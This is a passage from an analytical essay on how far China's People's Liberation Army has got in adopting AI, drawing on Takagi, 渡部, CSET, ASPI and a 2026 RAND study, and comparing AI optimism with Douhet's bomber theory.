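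Takagi compares this optimism with that of Giulio Douhet, the Italian theorist who argued in the 1920s that bombing cities would terrify citizens into demanding peace. In the Second World War no country surrendered because of bombing alone, and defenders developed radar and anti-aircraft guns. Takagi concludes that theorists go wrong when they expect one technology to decide wars, because too many other things affect the result.

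His counterexample is the tank. Germany worked out its ideas for armoured warfare in the 1920s, when the Treaty of Versailles forbade it to have tanks. In 1940 it defeated France, which had many better tanks but used them to support infantry. In 2022 he had asked whether AI would turn out like the tank or like the bomber.

The bomber is the closer match for Pang's scenario, since Douhet also wanted to bypass the army and act on the enemy's will. Kosovo complicates the comparison a little, because Slobodan Milošević gave way in 1999 after 78 days of bombing and no invasion, although he had also lost Russian support and had reason to fear a ground attack. Bombers mattered a great deal in the Second World War without doing what Douhet had promised. Likewise, even if nobody ever coerces a president with a mechanical mouse, AI could transform reconnaissance, command and supply.

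### How far the PLA has got

渡部 judges the PLA's progress against a timetable from a February 2017 journal article by Cai Mingchun and Lü Shoukun, which he found through Yatsuzuka. In the first stage, to 2020, the PLA would mainly upgrade existing equipment, automate command and add software to support decisions. By 2030 it would have highly autonomous weapons working closely with crewed ones. By 2045 it would quickly link forces in every domain and use AI to manage the resources of the whole government.

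渡部 judged that in early 2025 the PLA was still in the first stage, five years after its end date, and would struggle to complete the second by 2030. These dates were two researchers' forecast, so missing them is less serious than missing an official target. The judgement is still notable because 渡部 had written about China's AI revolution in 2018, relying mainly on Kania, and now thought that the PLA had been too optimistic at the time and that foreign researchers had come to share its optimism. This is a little unfair to Kania, who had already described some of the PLA's enthusiasm as perhaps irrational.

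His evidence about obstacles is older than his verdict. Much of it comes from *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a June 2024 study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The study draws on 59 Chinese-language journal articles from 2020 to 2022, nearly all published before the release of ChatGPT, so it can't establish where the PLA stood in 2025. It is still valuable as history. It shows that while some Americans worried that China would overtake them, Chinese experts worried that the PLA was behind, and that unreliable AI could start or widen a war, kill civilians or fire on its own side.

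渡部 also cites figures from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, which found that China led the world in research on 57 of 64 important technologies between 2019 and 2023, up from three between 2003 and 2007. A general shortage of Chinese science is therefore unlikely to be what holds the PLA back, but the figures don't measure how well the results of that research reach soldiers.

A more recent RAND study, *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), concentrates on that problem. It finds that many PLA decision-makers are starting to recognize that AI is difficult to integrate and could give an enemy new weaknesses to exploit. The study analysed more than 100 articles published between January 2024 and July 2025 in 16 journals with PLA ties. The main subjects were logistics and the "kill chain", the steps from finding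 a target to striking it.

Reports from several parts of China described units using AI to manage supplies, and others covered education and simulated training. Pang's vision depends heavily on faster decision-making in combat and cooperation among unmanned systems, but Wang and colleagues found only conceptual discussion of these abilities and no evidence of their use.

The articles also give people and data more importance than Pang seems to. Researchers complained that they lacked real data for training AI, especially from underwater and from complex air combat. Others worried about officers who don't know what to ask an AI system or when to distrust it. One writer in the *PLA Daily* compared AI to a violin, which is only as good as its player. If these writers are right, two armies with equally good algorithms could still perform very differently, which counts against Pang's view that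 algorithms will account for almost all the difference in performance.

In the RAND study, Wang and colleagues found little discussion of the dangers of uncontrolled AI or escalation, although Takagi had repeatedly found both in the *PLA Daily*. The different samples may explain this, because an engineer writing about sensors for a technical journal has less reason to discuss how wars start than a theorist writing for the newspaper.

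Shi Haiming and colleagues at the National University of Defense Technology were among the exceptions. They warned in 2024 that once a "hegemonic country" deploys autonomous weapons widely, less will deter it from intervening abroad. Pang describes much the same mechanism. Whether a PLA author treats it as an advantage or a danger may depend on which country's military has the weapons.

The PLA created an Information Support Force in April 2024 to run its networks, and it displayed unmanned units at a parade in Beijing in September 2025. The parade showed that the PLA has the machines, but not that they can coordinate while an enemy is jamming them. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that journals are also an imperfect guide, because units may be doing things that nobody publishes. Their sample ends in July 2025, and AI has improved a great deal since then. They suggest watching the PLA's exercises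 and its new unmanned systems, since using AI in realistic conditions is the best way for the PLA to get the data it lacks.
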